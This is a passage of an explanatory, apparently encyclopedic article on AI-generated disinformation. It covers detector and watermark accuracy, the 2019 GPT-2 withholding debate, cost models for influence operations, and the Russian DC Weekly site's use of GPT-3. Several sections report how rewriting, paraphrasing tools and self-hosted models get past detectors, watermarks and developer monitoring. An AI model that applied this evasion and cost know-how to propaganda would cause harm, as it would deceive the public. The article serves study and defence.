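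Earlier programs for spotting deception relied on the fact that people sometimes write differently when they lie. A language model writes false sentences in the same style as true ones, so a detector that relies on style can't tell them apart.

A volunteer who could look things up did better than the software, with an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.71. Another volunteer, who saw only the CNN articles and Grover's answers, scored 0.68. The comparison included only one person in each condition and about 100 examples, but the direction of the result is unsurprising.

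News publishers also use software to produce honest articles, so machine-written text is not necessarily fake news. One of the three machine-written texts in each round of the GLTR test came from Heliograf, a *Washington Post* program that writes reports on local sports results and elections for governor. Some of the small newspapers in the 2025 audit may have used AI only to edit a reporter's prose. A platform that treated every machine-written article as fake would penalize these publishers and still miss false articles written by people.

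### Detectors in 2026

Modern detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often than OpenAI's did. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, on documents from 24 public collections, including news, essays, fiction and scientific writing. It detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts. The true rate of false flags may be above zero, but even at 0.03%, about 97% of the detector's flags would be right in a collection where 1% of articles were machine-written. One author works for Pangram's maker.

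General language models have recently caught up with such specialised detectors. When Desai and colleagues asked them who had written each text, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also recognised 97% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. In a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 judged authorship correctly only 55% of the time, while the newest models scored above 90%. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, models from 2023 and early 2024 labelled nearly everything human, the next generation flagged too many human texts, and most of the 2026 models rarely made either mistake.

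In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, correctly labelled all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With a sample of only 200 human texts, the true error rate on human writing could still be around 1.5%, which would matter a lot if machine text were rare.

The evidence on current news is less clear, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after all the models they tested had been released. The general models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of them, but flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Either these flags were wrong or Pangram missed articles written by new models, and the test can't show which.

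Detectors do much worse on text that a model has rewritten than on text it wrote from scratch. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 versions of language models reduce each one to its main points and write it out again. They tested an earlier version of the detector Pangram, 3.3.2, on 400 rewrites from each model version. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it misclassified as human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version.

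Abstracts are shorter and more uniform than news, and Pangram has since retired that version. But a propagandist who has a model rewrite a genuine report with one detail changed does something quite similar, so the high scores for text written from scratch may not apply to the result.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to see how they handle a company's new model. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on a company's earlier versions usually caught at least 85% of the next version's rewrites. But the detectors caught only 27% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

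Using a separate detector for each of the 23 versions caught nearly everything, but together the detectors wrongly flagged about 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 kept false flags near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Developers therefore have to keep testing a detector, and a popular new model will sometimes get past it.

Text that a person wrote and a model polished is also hard to classify, partly because it is unclear what should count as machine-written. Pangram and GPTZero have a middle label for mixed text. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors very rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted, but did so much more often when the mixed label counted too. Keeping false accusations rare therefore means letting a good deal of edited text through. Detectors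 can miss even more text when it is deliberately disguised. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after software had reworded them to sound human.

Detection can now include identifying which laboratory's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, opinion pieces and news articles, then asked other models to name the laboratory behind each text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A platform could use this to alert developers when somebody misuses their models. Claude's accuracy was 35% for texts by models from the eight other laboratories, many of which publish models for anyone to download.

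### Watermarks

A developer can deliberately add a detectable trace to generated text. A text watermark uses a secret key to slightly change how the language model draws tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but a program with the key can test for it.

In a simple watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at every step, and the generator slightly favours one half. A person writing without the key picks favoured tokens about half the time, or about 200 times in 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. If the watermark raises the share to 60%, the text has about 240 favoured tokens, and a human text would reach that number by chance only about once in 30,000 times. In 100 tokens, the same share is 60 favoured tokens, which a human text would reach about once in 40 times. A watermark is therefore much more reliable in an article than in a short post.

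A watermark has an advantage over an ordinary detector because the chance of wrongly flagging a text can be calculated rather than estimated from sample texts. A new model can have a different vocabulary, as long as its developer has added the watermark.

Google's SynthID-Text refines this method. It uses the key and usually the four preceding tokens to score each candidate token, then picks one through a tournament of several rounds that high scorers tend to win. *Watermarking* (2026) describes a test on about 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini, in which the watermark had no statistically significant effect on users' feedback. The watermark is weaker in predictable text, because it can't favour one word over another when only one makes sense. Editing and paraphrasing also weaken it.

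Watermarks have recently become much more common, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic now uses a method based on SynthID-Text to mark text from models it released after 2 August 2026, and that users can't turn it off. By 8 November, Anthropic also listed the watermark for some older models. Anthropic says the watermark survives light edits but not a complete rewrite.

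So far, few people can check text for a watermark. Anthropic has opened its detection service only to selected organisations, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* was written without access to it. A newspaper that receives a suspicious article may have no way to test it, and would probably need a separate test for each developer's watermark.

A developer also can't force a watermark on people who run its model themselves, such as those who have downloaded GPT-2, because these users control how their software chooses tokens. So the absence of a watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

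### Why platforms look at accounts

Social media companies dealt with false accounts long before GPT-2, when people or simple programs wrote the messages. Solaiman and colleagues found that Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all stressed signals from outside the text when they described this work. These include how quickly an account writes, when it posts, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. If 200 accounts that supposedly belong to strangers all post from one address within a minute, a platform has good reason to suspect them, however well they write.

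In theory, a better language model removes the traces of machine generation from the text, though not the signals outside it. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a model which reproduced the patterns of human writing perfectly would leave a detector nothing to find in the text. Commercial detectors have worked better than this argument might suggest, but only because models still write in recognisable ways.

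Cost is another reason to start with accounts. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Desai and colleagues. A platform that checked a million articles a day would pay $27,000 a day even at the lower price. It would save most of that by running the detector only on accounts that already looked suspicious. Flags on those accounts would also be more reliable, because a larger share of their text would be machine-written.

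Account signals have weaknesses too. Schuster and colleagues note that they are noisy and incomplete when a story first appears, which is when stopping it would do the most good. These signals also provide little information about a private email, or about an article on the propagandist's own website that no one has shared yet.

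## The decision to withhold GPT-2 and the dispute over it

Detection helps only after a propagandist has a model. In February 2019, OpenAI tried to intervene before that point by withholding the full GPT-2. It published the smallest model, the code for generating text with it and the technical paper, but not the three larger models, the training code or WebText. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

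That announcement contained no plan for releasing the rest. In May, OpenAI adopted what it called "staged release", which means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time in between to study misuse. It also began sharing the two largest models with selected research partners.

| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI published | What it still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Smallest model (124 million parameters), sampling code, technical paper | Three larger models, training code, WebText |
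| May | Medium model (355 million), sample texts from all four models, a small part of WebText | Two largest models, except from partners |
| August | Large model (774 million), a template for sharing agreements, a first report on the episode | Full model, except from partners |
| 5 November | Full model (1.5 billion), a detector, an updated report | Most of WebText |

OpenAI argued that larger models are easier to misuse, that withholding them limits who can use them, and that the delay would give researchers time to study the danger. Critics disputed each of these claims, and some doubted that OpenAI believed its own argument.

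### Was the full model more dangerous?

OpenAI argued that a larger model produces coherent text more reliably, so a malicious user has less work to do. In May, it judged the medium model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full one. It published no measurements to support this at the time.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, disagreed in his article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang thought that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly. He also pointed out that OpenAI had chosen both the unicorn prompt and the best continuation, and that a nonsensical sentence is less noticeable in a story about talking unicorns. He later added a correction after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The correct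 samples, he wrote, were much closer to the hand-picked stories, which weakened part of his case.

Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, made a similar argument in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). He thought neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write human-quality news, because an article is several paragraphs long and draws on a lot of knowledge about the world. Propaganda also has to stay on message, which would take extensive human labour with either model.

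Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He was more worried about astroturfing, or faking public support, for example by posting comments under many invented names. People had done this before, but hiring writers is expensive and copied text is easy to recognise. GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments on any headline. He added that false news didn't need to be consistent either, as long as it roughly repeated the headline.

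Both arguments seem right, but they are about different kinds of text. GPT-2 was bad at long articles and much better at short comments. But Zelikman's example doesn't support withholding only the larger models, because a small model is better at producing two sentences than ten paragraphs. In the summer of 2019, anyone could probably have flooded a comment thread using the medium model.

The best evidence on whether a larger model wrote more convincing fake news came from OpenAI's partners at Cornell, whose readers found the full model's stories barely more credible than those of the 774-million-parameter model. In November, OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. The finding also suggests that the smaller model, released in August, had already made most of the full model's ability to produce convincing fake news public. OpenAI released the smaller model even though it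 said that month that early results on how readers responded to machine-written news had made it more cautious about releasing models.

### Who could copy it?

OpenAI acknowledged in February 2019 that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit the initial number of organisations that might do so. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, thought even this was futile, arguing in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019) that the published paper and blog post already made the model easy to reproduce.

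In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost about $53,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error, which gave roughly $100,000. A team could instead buy a machine for about $20,000 and train for ten months.

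Howard didn't take a side on whether OpenAI should release the model, but his estimate exposes a problem with withholding it. He thought the most likely serious misuse was by a foreign government, which, unlike students and small organisations, could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign. Zelikman conceded that the large companies and governments with most to gain from such a model could also build their own. He expected a copy to appear online within a few months and hoped lawmakers would use the time.

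Two attempts to copy the full model soon tested these predictions. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size in the spring of 2019. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which Leahy published in June, the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him the computing power for free through a programme for researchers. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to.

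Leahy's copy had about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published, but it performed worse. In a later *Addendum*, he reported a perplexity of 43.8 on WikiText-2 and 202 on Penn Treebank, compared with 29.4 and 65.9 for the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but OpenAI's paper left out details of the training, and he had guessed some of them wrong. He believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

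Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They published it shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they argued that many other people could do the same. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, close to Howard's initial figure, which he later doubled.

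They did have two advantages that most people lacked in February. Google provided the computing, as it had for Leahy, so the students didn't have to pay the $50,000 themselves. And although OpenAI had withheld its training code, by the summer Grover's developers had published code that worked nearly as well, which the students adapted, keeping most of its settings. The students also had to build a replacement for WebText, called OpenWebText, which outlasted their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month.

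### Why others held back

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model by then. Some limited their releases out of caution. The company Hugging Face kept its large conversational model private, Grover's developers gave their largest model only to researchers who applied, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a medium-sized version of its text generator.

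The delay therefore depended on the restraint of people OpenAI didn't control. Suppose six groups each have a working copy and each has an 80% chance of withholding it. The chance that all six withhold it is only 26% (0.8 to the power 6). When any one of several groups can act alone, the least cautious group decides for everyone, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse.

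Leahy's case shows how such restraint can develop. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Leahy's essay of the same name, quotes his account. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with him for an hour, and he came away impressed but still inclined to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Shlegeris's argument was only partly about GPT-2. He said that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones.

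Leahy accepted the norm but not OpenAI's view of the danger, and he still stood by most of his original objections. A sceptical commenter on LessWrong noted that Leahy gave up little by holding back a model that hardly worked, and suggested that attention from well-known researchers had swayed him. Leahy agreed that the model was weak, but thought that others could use it as a shortcut to a better one. The students at Brown considered the same question and decided to publish. They said they had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details and had failed.

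### Would delay help the defenders?

Finally, OpenAI argued that people would put the extra time to good use. Howard compared this to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to warn those who can fix it before publishing the details. An attack that arrives without warning is called a zero-day, and Howard didn't want AI researchers to treat such surprises as normal.

Zhang preferred to release the technology to everyone quickly. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People who know about Photoshop can doubt a suspicious picture, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Stalin's regime could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs partly because few people knew photographs could be altered. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for a dangerous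 deceptive technology, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

Zelikman replied that text is different because people use it for almost everything they tell each other. Readers who distrust a photograph can look for a written account, but it is less clear what they should do if they distrust all writing. He considered several remedies, including verified identities and relying only on trusted acquaintances, and found serious drawbacks in all of them. Zhang's analogy also leaves out the risk that suspicious readers will start to doubt true reports.

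Zellers and Cohen objected that withholding a generator hinders the people trying to detect its output. Zellers compared research on Grover to threat modelling, in which security researchers study an attack to defend against it. He argued that withholding research prototypes might increase the danger. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

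This objection was strongest between February and May, when researchers had only the smallest model. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and sampling method, which researchers could use to train a detector without access to the generator. OpenAI's best detector was also built on RoBERTa, which is not a text generator. But researchers could not use fixed samples to try new prompts, fine-tune the larger models or test other sampling methods.

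Zellers's policy was closer to OpenAI's than his argument suggests. His team published the smaller Grover models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking their applications. He admitted that this took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules itself. OpenAI had four partners: Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon (which studied the model's biases), and the University of Texas at Austin (which studied detection).

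OpenAI's partners also accepted fairly strict terms. Solaiman and colleagues reproduce a summary of the agreement, under which a partner had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. The partner could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. So OpenAI was getting advice on its release decisions from researchers whose publications it could block. There is no sign that it blocked any, and some of the partners' findings were unwelcome. Still, outsiders would have had more reason to trust the studies if they had not needed OpenAI's approval.

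Researchers without an agreement had to wait. Anandkumar argued that OpenAI's approach would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities most, because they had the least access to computing. Zhang worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and that researchers would lose the ability to check and build on each other's work. The approach did some harm of this kind; Grover's developers, for example, could compare their model only with the two smaller versions of GPT-2. The harm was fairly brief, since by August anyone could download a model half the size of the full one.

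### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. François Chollet, creator of the widely used software library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the charge at greater length in a February 2019 essay, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, which Zeus News reproduces. He thought GPT-2 was good work but "science-as-usual", and expected any of dozens of laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two, in which case withholding it achieved nothing.

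Lipton noted that the big news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's blog post, and inferred that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?* reports that OpenAI did brief selected journalists in advance, on condition that they waited to publish, but calls this standard practice. A better reason for suspicion is that OpenAI let some journalists try the full model when most researchers could use only the smallest version. If access was dangerous, it was odd to give it to reporters, although a supervised demonstration is much safer than a download.

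None of this establishes OpenAI's motive. Lipton himself thought both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI's staff had often talked about misuse and the fake articles may well have alarmed them. He had worried about machine-written text since 2015, when he trained a model to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He complained that a splashy press release was a poor way to begin a serious discussion. Howard thought the attention was deserved, because GPT-2 had stunned every layperson he had spoken to and earlier warnings from specialists had made little impression.

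OpenAI acknowledged at least one bad effect of the publicity. Its staff found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute these discussions to media coverage of the announcement.

### What OpenAI could see of malicious users

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues used the results to assess how dangerous GPT-2 was in the hands of amateurs, competent programmers and well-funded groups such as those working for governments.

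They thought that amateurs could do harm without much skill. In 2016, internet users had sent offensive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, until it produced offensive posts. GPT-2 didn't learn from its users, so people could not corrupt it this way, but they could give it malicious prompts. The amateurs who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

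Programmers had built tools that let people use GPT-2 on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Solaiman and colleagues worried about this because malicious groups organise on both, but they saw little immediate risk that anyone would turn the tools into a complete system for abuse. Some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few said they planned to misuse it, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to do so. OpenAI expected that an easy-to-use service for generating text would eventually let unskilled people do what then required a programmer.

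OpenAI could say much less about governments and sophisticated criminals. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not what they had done with them. Such groups don't discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI said it couldn't devote significant resources to fighting them.

OpenAI's failure to find misuse is therefore good evidence that amateurs did not misuse GPT-2, but very weak evidence that governments did not. Suppose the chance of misuse is initially 20% for each group. If OpenAI would notice misuse by amateurs 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance for amateurs to about 5%. If it would notice misuse by a government only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance for governments only to about 19%.

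Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect less skilled groups. It therefore had the least effect on well-funded groups, which they considered most likely to misuse GPT-2. They acknowledged this, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because motivated groups could replicate the model.

### What the nine months achieved

OpenAI held back the full model for almost nine months, but the public had access to a comparable one after about six, when the Brown students published theirs. By November, other laboratories had released larger models. OpenAI said it was continuing with its plan partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

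The delay produced some useful research, including the partners' studies, the sample texts and a better detector, but most of this work could have been done with the model public. Kreps and McCain, for example, could have run the same survey with a published GPT-2. The delay did allow OpenAI to see some results before each release decision, and it used them, although it isn't clear that any result would have stopped a release once replication had become easy.

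In August, MIT Technology Review quoted several researchers, who were divided over the staged release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that OpenAI belonged to, called it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had done little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual approach but questioned the fanfare.

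The most important result of withholding GPT-2 was probably the precedent it set. Before 2019, AI researchers published their models almost as a matter of course, but by that summer several groups were publicly explaining why they had or had not released theirs. The practice had obvious gaps, since Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they mostly could not find out how far other groups had got with their copies. They recommended better communication between laboratories and standard ways to share a model with vetted researchers, because negotiating each agreement separately was slow.

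Nobody can know whether the delay prevented any harm. Propagandists might have ignored the full model even if it had been available in February, or the delay might have deterred a few programmers who then lost interest. The record would look much the same in either case, and monitoring can't distinguish between them because OpenAI was looking for misuse of a model it hadn't released.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later suggested that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong. In a 2024 retrospective quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he compares this to financial trading, where someone can predict correctly and still lose money by acting too early. *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes his policy lesson, which is to support a few measures that would be good in any future instead of betting on one detailed account of the risk.

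### OpenAI's later view of its caution

In 2025, OpenAI seemed to side with its old critics. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump. It had therefore thought the best way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it did with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to learn about safety by releasing systems and watching how people use them.

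Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 decision before leaving OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he said that none of the caution over GPT-2 depended on expecting a sudden jump. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so it was an early case of the approach the company now recommended. He worried that OpenAI was setting a standard under which it would release models unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

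The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement was about disinformation, impersonation and spam, which were already problems, and did not mention a sudden jump in AI's abilities. But OpenAI also withheld the model partly to rehearse for more powerful systems. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that if researchers succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Brundage's description also fits the months after May better than it fits February, when OpenAI had not yet announced any further releases.

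### How developers have released models since

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and offered it through an API, which lets other programs send the model text and receive its output. Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness* quotes OpenAI's reasons: few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access. It could not do this with GPT-2, because people who had downloaded the model could keep it.

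Cost also kept others from matching GPT-3 for longer than secrecy had kept them from matching GPT-2. *Publication decisions for large language models* reports that comparable open models arrived more than two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It says open publication probably did little to speed up the leading laboratories, which by then had better models of their own and were limited more by computing power and skilled staff.

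GPT-2 remained OpenAI's last openly available language model for years, as Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* notes. In March 2025, OpenAI announced plans for another model with downloadable parameters. Lawfare treated the announcement as part of a sudden and significant shift towards openness among leading developers. OpenAI released two such models that August.

The comparison with GPT-2 returned in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, fearing that people would use it to attack computer systems. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that this time there was real evidence of danger, because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested it. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that Mythos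 completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the next best model averaged 16. In February 2019, OpenAI could offer only sample texts and its own judgement as evidence. As with GPT-2, however, others might still replicate the model, and some people feared that downloadable models would have similar abilities within six months.

Anthropic later released a version with safeguards to the public. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, saw the same trick as in 2019. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complains that Anthropic "played the media like a fiddle" and then sold the model anyway. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sold access to a restricted model, while OpenAI eventually let everyone download an unrestricted GPT-2.

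## How producers of false news have used language models

Since OpenAI released the full GPT-2, anyone has been able to use it to write false news, and much better models have followed. Whether a model saves a propagandist money depends mainly on how long a person takes to check its drafts and how many of them are usable:

cost per usable article = (cost of generating a draft + cost of reviewing it) / share of drafts that are usable

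Suppose a writer earns $6 an hour and takes two hours to write a false article, so each article costs $12. A model generates a draft for one cent, and the same writer checks it in 20 minutes, which costs $2. If half the drafts are usable, a usable article costs $4.02, about a third of the cost of writing one by hand. If only one draft in eight is usable, it costs $16.08, which is more than writing one by hand. The two methods cost the same when about one draft in six is usable.

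A cheaper model hardly changes this result. If half the drafts are usable, halving the cost of generation saves one cent per usable article, while halving the review time saves $2. Skipping the review cuts the total cost to two cents per usable article.

### What a propagandist could save

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, made this calculation for short social media posts. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert attempt to sway opinion. Drawing mainly on press reports about Russia's Internet Research Agency and a similar outfit, Cyber Front Z, Musser estimated that a worker earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. Nobody had measured how much faster such workers could review a post than write one, so Musser assumed they could review posts 2 to 10 times as fast, based on studies of programmers using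 AI.

At the middle of these ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, or 36 cents per post. Reviewing a post written by the model is six times as fast, so it costs 6 cents, and generating the post adds about a cent. If 75% of the model's posts are usable, each usable one costs a little over 9 cents, so using the model saves about $2.7 million on a campaign of 10 million posts. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and got an average saving of $3 million, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

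A campaign of 10 million posts is realistic for some governments. Musser estimates from Twitter's disclosures that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted at least 15 million tweets by December 2021.

On average, the model became cheaper than a human writer once 25% of its posts were usable. In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-3 far exceeded that rate, with 16 of 18 articles making the intended claim. GPT-2 would have been less certain to reach 25%, since even its coherent drafts could fail to make the intended false claim. Musser also warns that a model that saves money on tweets may not be reliable enough to save money on news articles.

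Building a special model for propaganda seldom makes financial sense on Musser's figures, which compare training one from scratch for $4.6 million with fine-tuning an existing one for $600. Even if the expensive model's output were always usable and the fine-tuned model's only 85% of the time, the expensive model would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts. Grover's developers had shown that a propagandist could afford to train such a model, but the cheaper option of fine-tuning removes most of the reason to do so.

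Musser also estimated how much downloadable models weaken the control a developer has when it monitors its users and closes the accounts of propagandists. If the propagandists' only alternative is to write by hand, a 4% chance of detection per post is enough to make them give up the developer's model. If they can switch to a downloadable model that is 90% as reliable, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

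These figures cover only the cost of writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more. If writing makes up 30% of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by two-thirds lowers the total by only 20%. Some propagandists may not want the saving. A government department whose budget depends on its number of staff has little reason to replace them, while a private firm that sells propaganda has more reason to.

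### DC Weekly

The most detailed evidence from a real operation concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had published more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One was the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated, including members of the US Congress.

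Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the site's articles before its exposure and, in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site's operators mostly copied stories word for word from partisan sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. From that date, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. According to a notice left in one article, the model was GPT-3.

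Other leftover notes revealed the operators' instructions. According to one, the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and according to another, it favoured Republicans. The model also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to use.

Most of this output was slanted rewriting of real reports, not fake news in the strict sense. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted and think the rest served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper. The model therefore probably helped most with making the site look legitimate. The yacht story required only one convincing fabrication, but rewriting so many reports without the model would have taken many writers.

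After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before, so Wack and colleagues sensibly compared the new rate with the busier period before that lull. They also found a significant jump in weekly output at the switch, but that result is less convincing because the jump came right after the lull.

Easier writing alone can't explain the increase, since copying a story takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The model may have helped in other ways. It could choose articles automatically, translate Russian ones and give mainstream reports the desired slant, so the operators were no longer limited to a few partisan sites. But the lull may also mean that the operators were reorganising, and they could have hired staff or received more money at the same time. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule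 out such changes.

The researchers also report that the site's topics became more diverse. They used a program to sort the words of each article into 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of the result, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is topic i's share of the article. An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the words are spread more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, a two-topic article scores 0.29 if a twelfth of its words are on the second topic, and 0.45 if a sixth are.

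Wack and colleagues call this almost a doubling, but it is an increase of about 55%. The score measures the mixture of topics within each article, so a site that published articles on 28 topics, each covering only one, would score 0. The increase held for every number of topics they tried, so the articles did change in some way, but it is weak evidence that the site covered more subjects.

In a separate test, Wack and colleagues found that the articles mentioned guns, crime and international news more in October than in June, and US domestic news less. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war that followed explain part of this. When the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, mentions of guns and crime still rose considerably. The rest might be due to a change of sources, since the operators started using Fox News as a source at the same time as they started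 using the model.

To test whether the new articles were less persuasive, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They asked 880 Americans how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found its website. Reading an article from either period substantially raised agreement with its claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods (p = 0.51).

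The survey, which used articles that a real operation had published, is consistent with the laboratory finding that GPT-3 can write persuasive propaganda. The older articles were copied from professional partisan outlets, so the model's articles were compared with the work of fairly skilled writers. But ten articles per period is a small sample, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups were equally persuasive. The study also doesn't measure how many people read the site.

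The operators apparently considered DC Weekly a success. After it was exposed, they set up several similar sites that posed as newspapers in other American cities.

### Operations exposed since 2023

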